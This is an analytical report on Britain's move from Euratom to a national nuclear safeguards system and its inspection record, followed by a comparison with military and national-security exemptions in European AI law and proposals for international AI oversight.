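When Britain voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union, the Court of Justice had already ruled that the country's military sites were outside Euratom's authority. The referendum asked only about the EU, and Euratom is a separate community with its own treaty. But the prime minister, Theresa May, gave notice of withdrawal from both in her letter of 29 March 2017, according to InFacts' *Leaving Euratom could wreak nuclear havoc*. Watt-Logic (2017), an energy blog, quotes the government's explanation that it was leaving Euratom because this went with leaving the EU, "not because we have a fundamental critique of the way that it works".

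### Did leaving the EU mean leaving Euratom?

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union sets out how a state leaves the EU, and Article 106a of the Euratom treaty applies it to Euratom. Prospect's *Euratom does the UK really have to leave* describes two readings of this: either a state that leaves the EU necessarily leaves Euratom too, or the same procedure applies to both communities and a state can use it to leave only one.

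The first reading fits how the communities work. According to EU Law Analysis (2017), they have always had the same members and have shared all their institutions since 1967. Monckton Chambers' *The dangers of fission* explains that Euratom adopts the EU's Commission, Council and Court. If Britain had left only the EU, it would have remained in a community whose institutions no longer had a British commissioner or judge. Steve Peers, a professor of EU law, thought the best interpretation was that a departing state had to leave both.

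The second reading, that leaving the EU did not require leaving Euratom, fits the wording better. Article 106a applies Article 50, replacing its references to the EU with references to Euratom. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* argues that drafters who wanted a single exit would have added Euratom to the text and kept the EU in it, and that substituting one for the other created a similar but separate process. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills also concluded that Britain had no legal duty to leave Euratom, and said that the withdrawal notice did not cite Article 106a.

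The government's white paper relied partly on a British act of 2008, under which a reference to the EU includes Euratom. But as a second commentary in World Nuclear News pointed out, that act covers only references in British acts and in instruments made under them, so it does not cover Article 50. The government's separate notice also suggests that its lawyers were not certain the exit was automatic, although a careful lawyer might have sent one anyway.

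The treaty text probably allowed Britain to stay in Euratom after leaving the EU. In practice, the other members would have had to agree on how a state outside the EU could take part in EU institutions, and they were not obliged to.

The government did not try to find out whether Britain could stay in Euratom after leaving the EU. A critic quoted in BrexitCentral's *We can't pick and choose the bits of EU membership we like* blamed its "absolutist position on the European Court", May's insistence on ending the Court's jurisdiction over Britain. BrexitCentral, which campaigned for a complete break, replied that he had misunderstood how closely the two treaties were linked. The government itself cited the legal link. The objection to the Court more likely explains why ministers accepted the stricter reading so readily and did not look for a way to remain. If Britain had remained, the Commission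 could still have taken it to that Court over its civil plants.

Some supporters of Brexit also disliked the decision to leave Euratom. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the official Leave campaign, attacked it, and members of parliament from both main parties questioned it, but Britain had already given notice. The University of Cambridge's *Brexit, Euratom and Article 50* pointed out that if Britain could change its mind about Euratom, it could also change its mind about Brexit. This made it hard for the government to reverse its decision on Euratom, because it did not want to reopen the question of Brexit.

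### A new law and a new regulator

Until the exit, British operators sent their accounts through ONR, the British nuclear regulator, to Euratom, which kept the central accounts and did the checking. The UK government's fact sheet *Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) describes Euratom as the accounting system for every British civil nuclear installation. Without a replacement, Britain could not have given the IAEA the reports it owed, and foreign suppliers would have had reason to stop exports.

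The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 inserted new sections into the Energy Act 2013, the law that governs ONR. Ministers then made the detailed rules in the *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*. A companion instrument, the *Nuclear Safeguards (Fissionable Material and Relevant International Agreements) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, defines some of the material covered and lists the relevant international agreements.

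Much of the new system copied the old one. Operators kept the same basic duties and at first used Euratom's form for describing a plant. The main new requirement was an accountancy and control plan, in which each operator explains how it will keep track of its material. ONR judges whether the plan is good enough for that plant, whereas Euratom's rules had mostly told operators what to do.

*The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* also require ONR to publish each year's withdrawals from safeguards and the stocks of civil plutonium and uranium. Britain had promised in 1998 to publish its withdrawals, but only as a matter of policy. Leaving Euratom therefore made this part of the system slightly more open, because a government would now have to change the law to stop publishing.

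### Agreements with the IAEA and with suppliers

Euratom was the third party to Britain's old agreement with the IAEA, so the agreement could not continue after the exit. Britain and the IAEA signed a replacement, INFCIRC/951, and an additional protocol on 7 June 2018. Both took effect at 11 pm on 31 December 2020, when Euratom safeguards ended.

The UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024) keeps the old agreement's rules on the facilities list, the IAEA's choice of plants and withdrawals for national security reasons. The largest change is in Article 7, which makes Britain itself responsible for the national accounts of nuclear material that the IAEA checks.

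Nuclear trade required separate agreements, because several supplier countries will not export nuclear material or equipment without a treaty that governs its use. The *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019), from the business and energy department (BEIS), listed new nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. Britain already had an agreement with Japan, dating from 1998, and the two governments exchanged notes in February 2019 to confirm how it would work without Euratom. They were still negotiating a permanent amendment that summer.

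Euratom became a foreign supplier and customer for Britain. Their cooperation agreement, published as the European Union's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2020), covers the safe and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. ONR now handles reports under all five arrangements and sends them to the partners through the energy department.

Property was a smaller problem. The withdrawal agreement of January 2020 ended the Community's title to the special fissile material in British civil plants and generally passed ownership to the companies that held it. It also transferred Euratom's safeguards equipment in Britain to the British government, which had to pay for it. The transfer also helped the IAEA, which had shared some seals and cameras with Euratom.

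### The timetable and the cost

Britain first planned to leave Euratom in March 2019. A House of Commons committee warned that a safeguards system of Euratom's standard would probably not be ready by then, and that the project came "at a cost of millions". New Power, a trade journal, reports that the committee wanted a longer transition because power stations supplying 21% of Britain's electricity depended on imported materials.

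The committee was largely right about the date. BEIS maintained that it had done everything necessary for an exit in March 2019, by which it meant having a system that could meet Britain's obligations to the IAEA. It did not expect to match Euratom's effectiveness and coverage until the end of 2020. Britain had already agreed on a transition period that kept the Euratom treaty in force until then, according to BEIS's *First quarterly update to Parliament on Euratom* (2018). If the withdrawal talks had failed, British civil material would have spent up to 21 months under a weaker system.

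ONR's safeguards team grew from six people to 26, ONR (2022) reported after its first year. It also had to build new processes and computer systems, and the last months of that work took place during the pandemic.

The most detailed official account of the cost is the *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) by the energy department, DESNZ, which is also responsible for the regulations. Before the exit, officials estimated that the new system's costs would exceed its benefits by £63 million over ten years. They expected businesses to bear only about £1.3 million of this.

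The estimate for businesses looks far too low. Most of the operators that gave a figure reported costs of between £400,000 and £900,000 in the first two and a half years. At the midpoint of that range, three companies would have spent £1.95 million in total. The comparison is rough because the estimate used 2014 prices and the companies may have included ONR's fees in their figures. The government paid for ONR's safeguards work for the first 15 months, and since April 2022 ONR has recovered most of the cost from operators.

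For the review, the department also asked the main operators and ONR how successful the new system was in being as good as Euratom's. Of those who responded, 55% called it moderately successful and 33% very successful. These and the other percentages in the review (44% and 66%) fit a total of nine respondents, so the 55% probably represents five organisations. Operators can judge how much work the rules cause them, but they are poorly placed to judge whether an inspector would catch them diverting plutonium. The review found the best support for the system in the fact that the IAEA had continued to reach its yearly conclusions about Britain.

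### Inspection before and after

The UK government's *The UK's current Nuclear Safeguards Regime* (2017) gives figures for Euratom inspection in 2014. Euratom's totals for its last years in Britain are unconfirmed. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* and the one for 2025 provide the comparison:

| | Euratom system, 2014 | British system, 2024 | British system, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections by Euratom or ONR | About 220 | 26 | 20 |
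| Effort | About 1,000 person-days | No figure given | No figure given |
| IAEA inspections | No figure given; some were joint with Euratom | 37 | 31 |
| Where the IAEA inspected | Parts of Sellafield and Capenhurst (as of 2017) | Four facilities on two sites | Four facilities on two sites |
| Who was subject to the system | More than 100 facilities and other holders | 67 material balance areas, plus more than 130 small holders | 67 material balance areas, plus more than 130 small holders |

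On these numbers, inspection by the main safeguards body fell by about 90%. The real change is hard to measure because the two bodies counted different kinds of work.

Euratom inspectors mainly checked the material itself, taking their own measurements. They were at Sellafield three weeks out of four and at enrichment plants every month, but visited some small holders of nuclear material only once in several years. The 220 inspections took about four and a half person-days each.

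ONR inspections mainly check the operator. ONR lists five types, which cover the accounts, the yearly inventory, the plant's design, the accountancy and control plan, and systems such as measurement or tracking. In an inventory inspection, for example, ONR evaluates whether the operator has counted its material properly. Inspectors compare a plant with its declared design, but none of the five types consists of measuring the material independently. ONR also does much of its work at a desk, and in 2025 it assessed every accounting report operators sent, about 500,000 lines of data.

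The count of ONR inspections also depends on what ONR includes. Its annual report for the financial year 2021/22 gives 56 safeguards "intervention activities", a term ONR uses for more than one kind of regulatory work, so the drop to 26 and then 20 may partly reflect a narrower definition.

The IAEA's 31 visits in 2025 were all to four facilities, so most British sites received none. Euratom's 220 were to sites across the country and included some joint visits with the IAEA. Adding ONR's 20 inspections to the IAEA's 31 therefore gives a total of 51 that cannot be compared directly with Euratom's.

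Inspection had also been falling long before Brexit. From 1994, Euratom spent between 1,400 and 1,750 person-days a year at Sellafield alone, according to Hansard (2001). By 2014 the total for the whole country was about 1,000 person-days. In 2022 Sellafield stopped reprocessing, which had needed the most continuous inspection. Even if Britain had stayed, Euratom would probably have sent fewer inspectors in 2025 than in 2014.

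Even after these allowances, there is a large loss of inspection effort. To match the effort of Euratom's 220 inspections, ONR's 20 would each have needed 50 person-days. ONR's team is unlikely to have spent that much, since it had 26 members in its first year and has hundreds of thousands of lines of accounts to check.

Britain's exit also ended an automatic check on nuclear material shipped between Britain and the EU. Euratom compared each declared shipment within the EU with the receipt declared at the other end. If a British plant had reported sending 500 kg of uranium to Germany and the German plant had reported receiving 480 kg, a single database would have shown the difference. ONR receives only the British plant's report. The authorities can still compare the two reports, but they now have to do it across a border and between two systems.

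### Records that do not match

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) rated 18 of its 20 inspections in 2025 green, meaning it took no formal action. It rated the other two amber because of gaps in compliance, up from one in 2024. It also carried out desk-based assessments of two accountancy and control plans and rated both amber. ONR did not name the operators but was satisfied that they were correcting the problems on time. Such plans had been the most disputed part of the system in the 2023 review, where operators complained that the plans took too much work and that ONR's expectations were unclear.

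Another problem is that ONR's reports to the IAEA differ from the records at British sites, as ONR acknowledges. The domestic regulations and the IAEA agreement require different reports, and the differences appear when ONR converts the domestic reports into the IAEA's format. In its report for 2024, ONR located the problem at Capenhurst, the enrichment site. In the next report it referred to "UK sites" in general. The problem may have spread, or ONR may only have described it more loosely.

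ONR's explanation is plausible, and the IAEA raised no significant issues about its access to British plants. But an inspector would also expect to see a difference between the books and the reports if somebody had concealed a loss. If conversion produces such differences every year, the IAEA has to explain each of them before it can identify one with another cause. ONR does not give the number of differences or the quantities involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether they amount to grams or tonnes.

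### The rule changes of 2026

The government announced a revision of the 2019 regulations on 23 April 2026. The amended rules took effect in July, according to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) and ONR's guidance for inspectors.

The revision should remove one source of trouble with the IAEA, because operators will describe their plants on the IAEA's form instead of Euratom's. The change will take three years. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), existing plants must keep reporting design changes on the old form for the first year. Euratom's form will therefore stay in use in Britain until the middle of 2027, more than six years after Euratom's inspectors left.

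Several deadlines in the 2019 rules made it hard for ONR to report to the IAEA on time. Britain has to tell the IAEA about a change in a plant's design within 30 days, but the old rules gave operators all 30 days to tell ONR, which could leave ONR no time to read the form. Operators now have 23 days. For exports, operators had to give ONR seven days' notice before packing the material, although Britain had to give the IAEA at least ten days' notice before the material left the last plant. Operators must now give ONR 13 days' notice. The government first proposed stricter limits but relaxed them after operators objected.

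The revision also closed a gap in enforcement. ONR can issue "particular safeguard provisions", which are rules for a single plant, much like the Commission's decisions addressed to operators under Euratom. Under the 2019 regulations, breaching these provisions was not an offence. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), Earl Russell asked why the gap had lasted seven years. The minister answered that closing it required a statutory instrument, which the government was now introducing. The gap had probably done little harm, since ONR had not issued any such provisions by 2023. But Euratom had used its equivalent to specify the measurement points and cameras at every large plant, so the absence of any ONR provisions is a sign of how differently ONR works.

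Other changes tighten some rules and relax another. Operators must keep their accounts for 30 years instead of five, which will help trace old discrepancies. They must also give 200 days' notice before turning a plant into a different type of facility. But they no longer have to send a special report when they find more material than they expected. The government said this report duplicated ONR's general incident procedure, which still covers such gains. Dropping it is reasonable as long as safeguards inspectors see the notices sent under that procedure.

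The 2023 review also recommended abolishing ONR's duty to write a separate annual report on safeguards, but whether the final regulations did so is unconfirmed. The inspection figures come from that report, so if the duty was abolished, figures for later years may be harder to find.

### An inspector from outside

In its 2017 fact sheet, the government said a fundamental principle of international safeguards is that "verification is independent of the country". ONR is independent of the companies it inspects, but it is a British public body that applies British law. Since 2021, the IAEA's inspectors have been the only regular ones from outside Britain, and in 2024 and 2025 they routinely inspected only four facilities.

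While Britain was in Euratom, the IAEA could leave the inspection of most British plants to another international inspectorate. It no longer can, but it has not taken over those inspections. The IAEA could select more plants from the British list, but it has little reason to, because its inspectors are more useful in non-nuclear-weapon states.

Britain also gave up oversight by an outside authority that could take its government to court. When the Commission threatened to sue over the B30 pond at Sellafield, ministers had to respond, although the threat worked slowly.

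ONR has no comparable power over the government, but it may have more power over operators than Euratom did. It can prosecute them, whereas the Commission could not even fine them. The new system could well be more effective against careless accounting by a company. It is weaker if the government itself wants material moved and the company, which at Sellafield is state-owned, complies.

Under INFCIRC/951, the IAEA's Board of Governors can still demand action from Britain and, if that fails, report it. But these powers, set out in Articles 18 and 19, apply only to facilities that the IAEA has selected for inspection. They would not cover a problem like the one at B30 if the pond were not among the four selected. Three arbitrators, instead of the earlier five, can settle other disputes about the agreement, but they cannot review a finding by the Board that verification has failed.

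Suppliers are the other source of outside pressure on Britain. Britain must still report to the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Euratom on material it received under promises of peaceful use. A supplier that lost confidence in those reports could stop trading, which matters because Britain imports its uranium. But this pressure protects only material covered by those promises, and suppliers learn about problems mainly from the accounts ONR sends, whereas Euratom's inspectors could go and look for themselves before the exit.

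The exit had less effect on the boundary between civil and military material, where Britain kept its right to withdraw material from safeguards. But at most sites, only the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would now notice a withdrawal that Britain did not declare.

### Sellafield's plutonium and the store of 2028

The IAEA's small presence in Britain matters less if it covers the most dangerous material, which is the separated plutonium at Sellafield. Britain has about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, almost all of it at Sellafield and some of it owned by foreign customers. This is around 17,500 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The stock has stopped growing because Britain no longer reprocesses fuel.

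The plutonium is in cans, some of which are decades old. Sellafield plans to open the Sellafield Retreatment Plant in 2028 to repackage the plutonium, in some cases after treating it. The cans will then go into long-term storage in a modern building, the Sellafield Product and Residue Store.

Moving plutonium from a store that the IAEA inspects to a new store that it had not selected could have ended the agency's routine checks on the material. The plutonium would have stayed in the civil accounts, with no withdrawal from safeguards. The energy department and the IAEA have therefore agreed that the agency will select the new store when the retreatment plant starts work. ONR says the aim is to keep the present quantity of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards. Its reports for 2024 and 2025 both give 2028 as the date.

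The retreatment plant will be harder to inspect than the store, because its workers will open the cans and handle loose powder. ONR's reports mention the selection of the store but not of the plant.

In January 2025 the government decided to immobilise the British-owned plutonium, which means locking it into a solid, durable material and eventually burying it. This will take decades, and the plutonium will stay under safeguards in the meantime. Under Article 11 of the agreement, safeguards end only when the IAEA determines that material has been consumed or diluted beyond use, or has become impracticable to recover. Britain could still withdraw the plutonium for national security reasons before then, but it would have to notify the IAEA in advance and would be breaking its 1998 promise.

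## Military exemptions in AI law and proposals

The two main European legal texts on artificial intelligence (AI), the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both exclude defence. Unlike Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, neither ties its exemption to anything an inspector could find on site.

### The AI Act's test of purpose

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

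Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, whatever the type of organisation, so the same system can be inside the law for one use and outside it for another. A private contractor that analyses satellite pictures for an army benefits from the exclusion just as the army does. A defence ministry that used AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs would have a weak claim to it, because the purpose is recruitment.

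Recital 24, part of the act's preamble, sets out how the military exemption should work. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. If someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the act applies to that use, and the new user must make sure that the system complies. A company that sells a system for both military and civil purposes must also comply. Under the recital's closing lines, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, an army's own use of a civil product, modified or not, stays outside the act.

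Take a program that recognises vehicles in pictures from a drone:

| What happens | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A company sells the program only to an army | Outside |
| The army lends it to a rescue service during a flood | Inside for the rescue work, and the rescue service must make sure that it complies |
| The company sells it to the army and the police | Inside, and the company must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
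| The company sells it to farmers, and the army later buys a copy | The product is inside, the army's use outside |

Duties under the act depend on how risky the use is. The rescue service might have few, but a police force that borrowed the program to track suspects could have many, and might need technical documents that the army keeps secret.

Article 2(3) also does not require anyone to give notice when an AI system moves between civil and military use. Under the exclusion, an army can start using a commercial AI system without giving notice, whereas Britain must give notice before it withdraws even a shielding container from nuclear safeguards. When a military system moves to civil use, compliance depends on the new user recognising that the law now applies.

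The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention models. A company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market must follow the act's rules for models even if some of its customers are armies. It is less clear whether those rules apply to a model trained solely for a defence ministry, although the ministry would probably argue that the duties start only when someone puts a model on the market.

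The European Union amended the act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is meant to simplify how the rules are implemented. It is unconfirmed whether the amendment changed Article 2(3).

### Two exemptions in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty obliges governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its text covers national security and national defence in different paragraphs (Council of Europe, 2024).

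Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though a government may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. To be exempt, the activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and must respect the country's democratic institutions.

Article 3(4) reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion has no conditions and gives governments no choice. "Related to" and "relating to" are also broader than the AI Act's "exclusively". A logistics system that served both an army and a civil ministry would not qualify for the AI Act's exemption, but its military use would clearly relate to defence.

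Whether the convention applies therefore depends on what an activity or matter concerns, which is closer to a test of purpose than of the user or the system. Its explanatory report keeps dual-use systems within the convention to the extent that their use is unrelated to national security. On this point the two European texts have much the same effect.

Article 3(3) also generally excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a laboratory trained a very capable model, for civil or military customers, much of the work would fall outside the convention even without a defence exemption.

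### Who asked for them

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and Parliament kept that exclusion in its June 2023 position. The argument was over whether to exclude national security too, which the Commission had not mentioned separately. The member states' governments added a national security exclusion to their joint position in December 2022, but Parliament did not want it.

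Investigate Europe, a cooperative of journalists, obtained records of closed meetings between the member states' ambassadors. It reported in January 2025 that France had led efforts to weaken the act's limits on security uses and had insisted on keeping security and defence out of its scope. According to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, the negotiators settled the present wording in the final stages of their talks. They reached a political agreement in December 2023.

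The AI Act's military exclusion is less like the Euratom bargain than it first appears. In 1956 France's partners first proposed to include its weapons and then gave way. Nobody with a vote on the AI Act seriously proposed to include armies, so the military exclusion was not a concession. Parliament did concede the wider exclusion for national security, which probably made the deal easier for France and other governments to accept. But France had other demands too. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict rules for general-purpose models, and it hesitated over the final text until February 2024. There is no good way to tell how much the security exclusion contributed to France's consent.

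The convention's defence exemption comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which says that matters relating to national defence are not within the organisation's scope. The drafters therefore had little choice but to exclude defence, and Article 3(4) repeats the statute's phrase almost word for word.

The national security paragraph is more likely to reflect bargaining. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the talks although they are not members of the Council of Europe. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty only makes sense in light of such negotiation, which affected how it covers public authorities and private companies. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls the exemptions the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". That is plausible, and the United States, Britain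 and the European Union all signed on the first day, but it is a trade journal's judgement and does not show that any of them would have refused to sign without the exemptions.

### The objections and the governments' reply

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which defends civil liberties, opposed a general security exception while the convention was under negotiation. ECNL (2023) argued that human rights treaties already allow governments to restrict some rights for national security, but only if each restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. A government that wants to read someone's messages therefore has to justify doing so. A blanket exception would remove that requirement for any system labelled as national security.

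ECNL and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, later made the same complaint about both texts. ECNL warned that governments could use intrusive AI whenever they invoked national security. This objection is mostly about domestic surveillance. The AI Act applies when police use facial recognition cameras to find a thief, but an intelligence service could run the same cameras outside the act. Verfassungsblog expects this distinction to cause problems because national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

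The convention's final text partly addresses ECNL's criticism, since activities that a government exempts for national security must still respect human rights law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", and notes that it applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. The phrase fits the defence exemption better, because that exemption has no conditions. But the condition on the national security exemption adds little, because governments already had to obey human rights law, and the convention's transparency and oversight requirements do not apply to the activities they exempt.

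Governments reply that they never transferred their powers over defence and security. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*) bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military systems, it adds that the treaties cover defence policy separately and that this policy is subject to public international law, such as the law of armed conflict.

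This reply is convincing for an army's own weapons, but less so for a surveillance product sold by a private company, which the Union could regulate like other products. The Court of Justice has also rejected the idea that EU law stops applying whenever a government invokes national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, it held that EU law still applied when a government ordered private companies to keep data for security reasons. Verfassungsblog raises the possibility of a ruling that would bring the AI Act's exclusion into line with earlier case law.

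The Court took a far more generous view of military activity in the Jason case. The two rulings are consistent if the judges distinguish what the state does itself from what it makes companies do. That distinction is harder to apply to AI, because armies and intelligence services buy much of their AI from companies that also sell it to other customers.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

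Neither European text provides for international inspectors. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger system. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) rather than companies or individual AI projects.

The organisation would agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each government would write these into its law, for instance by requiring developers to get a licence, and its own regulator would deal with the companies. The organisation would then check the country's laws and regulator against the standards, and certify the country if they met them. If the regulator stopped doing its job, the country could lose its certificate.

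The model comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines rather than inspecting every aircraft. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' controls on money laundering and names the countries with serious weaknesses. Being named makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there.

The certificate would be valuable because trade would depend on it. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, especially specialised chips, to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to adopt both rules to be certified.

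Suppose country A is certified and country B is not. B's carmaker trains its driver-assistance software at home. A turns the cars away at the border, and A's chip companies are not allowed to supply B's data centres. This gives B's carmaker a reason to ask its own government for better regulation. A would risk its own certificate by making an exception for B, so other members have less need to police each ban themselves.

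B could not ignore this pressure if A's members were the United States, the European Union and Japan, but it would matter much less if they were a handful of small markets. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether anyone had used AI from B to design a gearbox, since the gearbox would look the same either way. The chip controls would be easier to apply, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

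Certification is less intrusive than Euratom safeguards. Euratom's inspectors measured the plutonium, whereas the certifying organisation would examine the regulator that examines the companies. A government could accept certification without letting foreigners read a company's code. The drawback is that a country with good laws but a lenient regulator might keep its certificate for some time.

The proposal covers only civilian AI. Armed forces would not need a licence, and the organisation would not review how defence ministries oversee their own systems. This keeps foreign auditors away from the programmes that governments guard most closely, and lets states agree on civil standards before they agree on anything about weapons. The trade rules also fit civil products much better because they work by stopping exports at customs. That can lose a car-exporting country customers, but it does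 not affect an army that uses AI at home.

Under the proposal, China could expect to buy chips once it was certified, and its army, which the system would not cover, might then use some of them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, partly for military reasons. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington seems unlikely to relax controls aimed at the Chinese armed forces in return for a certificate that does not cover them.

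### Later proposals

The United Nations General Assembly addresses civil and military AI in separate resolutions. Its first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, covers only the "non-military domain", as do the scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI governance that it set up in August 2025. Governments can therefore discuss civil AI without reopening their disputes over autonomous weapons, but the panel cannot advise them on a danger that arises in a military laboratory.

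Other proposals leave no room for such a limit because they respond to a different fear. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement makes no exception for armies. An exception would defeat its purpose if the worry is that nobody, including an army, could control such a system.

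In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan with a similar scope, but it is closer to nuclear deterrence than to a treaty with inspectors. They expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects. A state would have little reason to threaten a rival's commercial data centres but ignore a secret military one.

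The scope of these proposals depends on the harm they are meant to prevent. Proposals to deal with unsafe products, discrimination or careless companies can exempt the military and still achieve most of their aims, but proposals to prevent loss of control, or to stop one state from gaining a decisive lead, have to cover military AI as well.

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside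 auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work.

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes most of the accord's terms, which do not mention military systems. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and apply to models "during training and deployment". Read literally, this includes a model that a company trains for the Pentagon. In the Jason case, the Court of Justice took a treaty's silence on military activity to mean that the treaty did not cover it, but a reader could as easily take the accord's silence to mean that it does cover military systems.

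The practical effect is small in either case. The accord binds no government, so it does not cover models that the armed forces train themselves. It also asks companies to ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", which does not rule out a model breaking into an enemy's network when a military customer intends it to.

The US and Chinese governments' announcements on their AI dialogue, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two results. None of these texts mentions military AI or rules it out.

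The choice of officials suggests a civil agenda. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the dialogue is part of the US-China trade talks, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the topics Bessent named were AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Before the next summit, he added the exchange of methods for testing advanced models "before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A military model may never be released, so a rule triggered by release would not cover it.

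The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could still cover military systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that if an incident affected the command of nuclear weapons, both leaders should be told quickly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in the same article that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Reporting rules for companies would not cover accidents within the armed forces.

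### A promise about military use

By the American account, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI directly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

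China's published account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the report does not mention military decisions. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but his account is the only detailed one.

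Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved in some sense, and a drone's choice of a single vehicle may not count as a major action. Even with good definitions, an inspector could not tell from a weapon's hardware whether a person had made the decision, and would probably need records that no army would willingly hand over.

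The Shenzhen promise also covers the use of AI, not its development. Both countries could keep it while training military models of any size, without having to declare them. The European exemptions keep military AI out of civil rules. The Shenzhen promise adds a rule for the military, but nobody has offered to check compliance with it.

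## Could a military exemption make civil AI oversight acceptable?

A treaty that sent international inspectors into AI laboratories and data centres could include a defence exemption like Euratom's. The exemption might persuade governments to sign, but it might also exclude the projects that worried them most.

### The case for an exemption

States guard military secrets more closely than almost anything their companies do. China and the United States are very unlikely to show each other's inspectors the models their militaries use to choose targets. With an exemption, negotiators could set those models aside and work on civil ones. In 1956 France refused to open its weapons programme to inspection, but it has admitted Euratom's inspectors to its civil plants for more than sixty years.

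Governments may also have more to agree on in civil AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that the zero-sum logic of national security, in which one state's gain is another's loss, may apply less to non-military uses. For example, two rivals that would never limit their targeting software could both gain from stopping criminals from getting a chatbot's help with a pathogen.

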